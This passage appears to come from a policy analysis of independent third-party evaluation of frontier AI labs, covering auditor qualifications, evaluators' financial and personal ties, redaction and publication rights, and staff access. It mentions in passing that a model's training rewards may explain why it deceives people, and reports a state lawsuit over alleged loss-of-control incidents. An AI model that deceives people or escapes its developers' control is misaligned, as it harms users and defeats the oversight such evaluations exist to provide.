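Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep its promise with a thorough investigation and another with a brief review by a friendly firm. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

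Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluation and to specify how extensive it must be. The EU's AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators, according to NPR, although it imposes binding duties for high-risk systems such as those used for welfare screening. In the United States, state measures on outside audits include Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor registry.

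A legal duty may still achieve little if legislators define it badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The centre, which campaigns for digital rights, warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

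### How independent the evaluators are

AI companies choose their own evaluators, and some of those evaluators have other ties to them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. NPR notes that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, and that neither company mentioned the possible conflict in its press release.

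A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic. But if it earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, it has a reason to avoid findings that would discourage them.

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed several other ties to them. The companies give it access to unreleased models and free use of paid products, and it acknowledges that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

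Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI, which Goodfire now evaluates, considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

Embedding evaluators could strengthen such ties. Chiodo describes evaluators who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday nights and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people above all, and they can't question employees closely without getting to know some of them.

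It would also be hard to find evaluators with no ties, because the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with those they assess.

Personal ties seem less worrying than the companies' power to choose their evaluators. An evaluator can disclose a staff member's friendship and keep that person off the project, but disclosure does much less to relieve the pressure of knowing that a company may not invite the evaluator back after a harsh report. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators, or by paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to. Congress created a weapons-testing office independent of the buyers for a similar reason. Anthropic itself says there is no settled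 system for funding independent evaluation.

### Who decides what the public learns

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed within days.

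Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

The companies have reasonable grounds for some secrecy. Anthropic says details of its safety work could help malicious actors, and information about computing power or training is commercially sensitive. Reuters' sources say the companies also fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. One proposed safeguard would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it even harder for companies to share a small group of experts.

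Redaction is difficult because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, how a company rewards a model during training may be valuable to a competitor and may also explain why the model deceives people. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

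Anthropic now has three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. Anthropic can't veto its findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. That is a good compromise for METR, but Anthropic still decides who advances from the first tier, which gives new evaluators who want to advance a reason to be agreeable.

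OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also forbids redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects the conclusion, but readers have to accept the underlying evidence without being able to check it, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

An opinion article in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold from the public version of an evaluation. That version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redaction and any serious disagreement with the company. This seems better than letting the evaluator or the company decide, because an evaluator may underestimate how useful a detail would be to an attacker, and a company has an interest in overstating it.

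Companies also have legal reasons to be careful about what they put on record. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A candid audit report could become evidence in such a case. That gives a company a motive to narrow the audit, but it also makes the report more valuable to everyone else.

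The rules on conversations with staff may matter as much as the rules on redaction. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The need for confirmation guards against publishing rumours, and repeated refusals would make OpenAI look bad. But the arrangement works only if employees are willing to talk.

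CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees before the programme began. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, employees who notice a problem may decide it is safer not to tell an evaluator.
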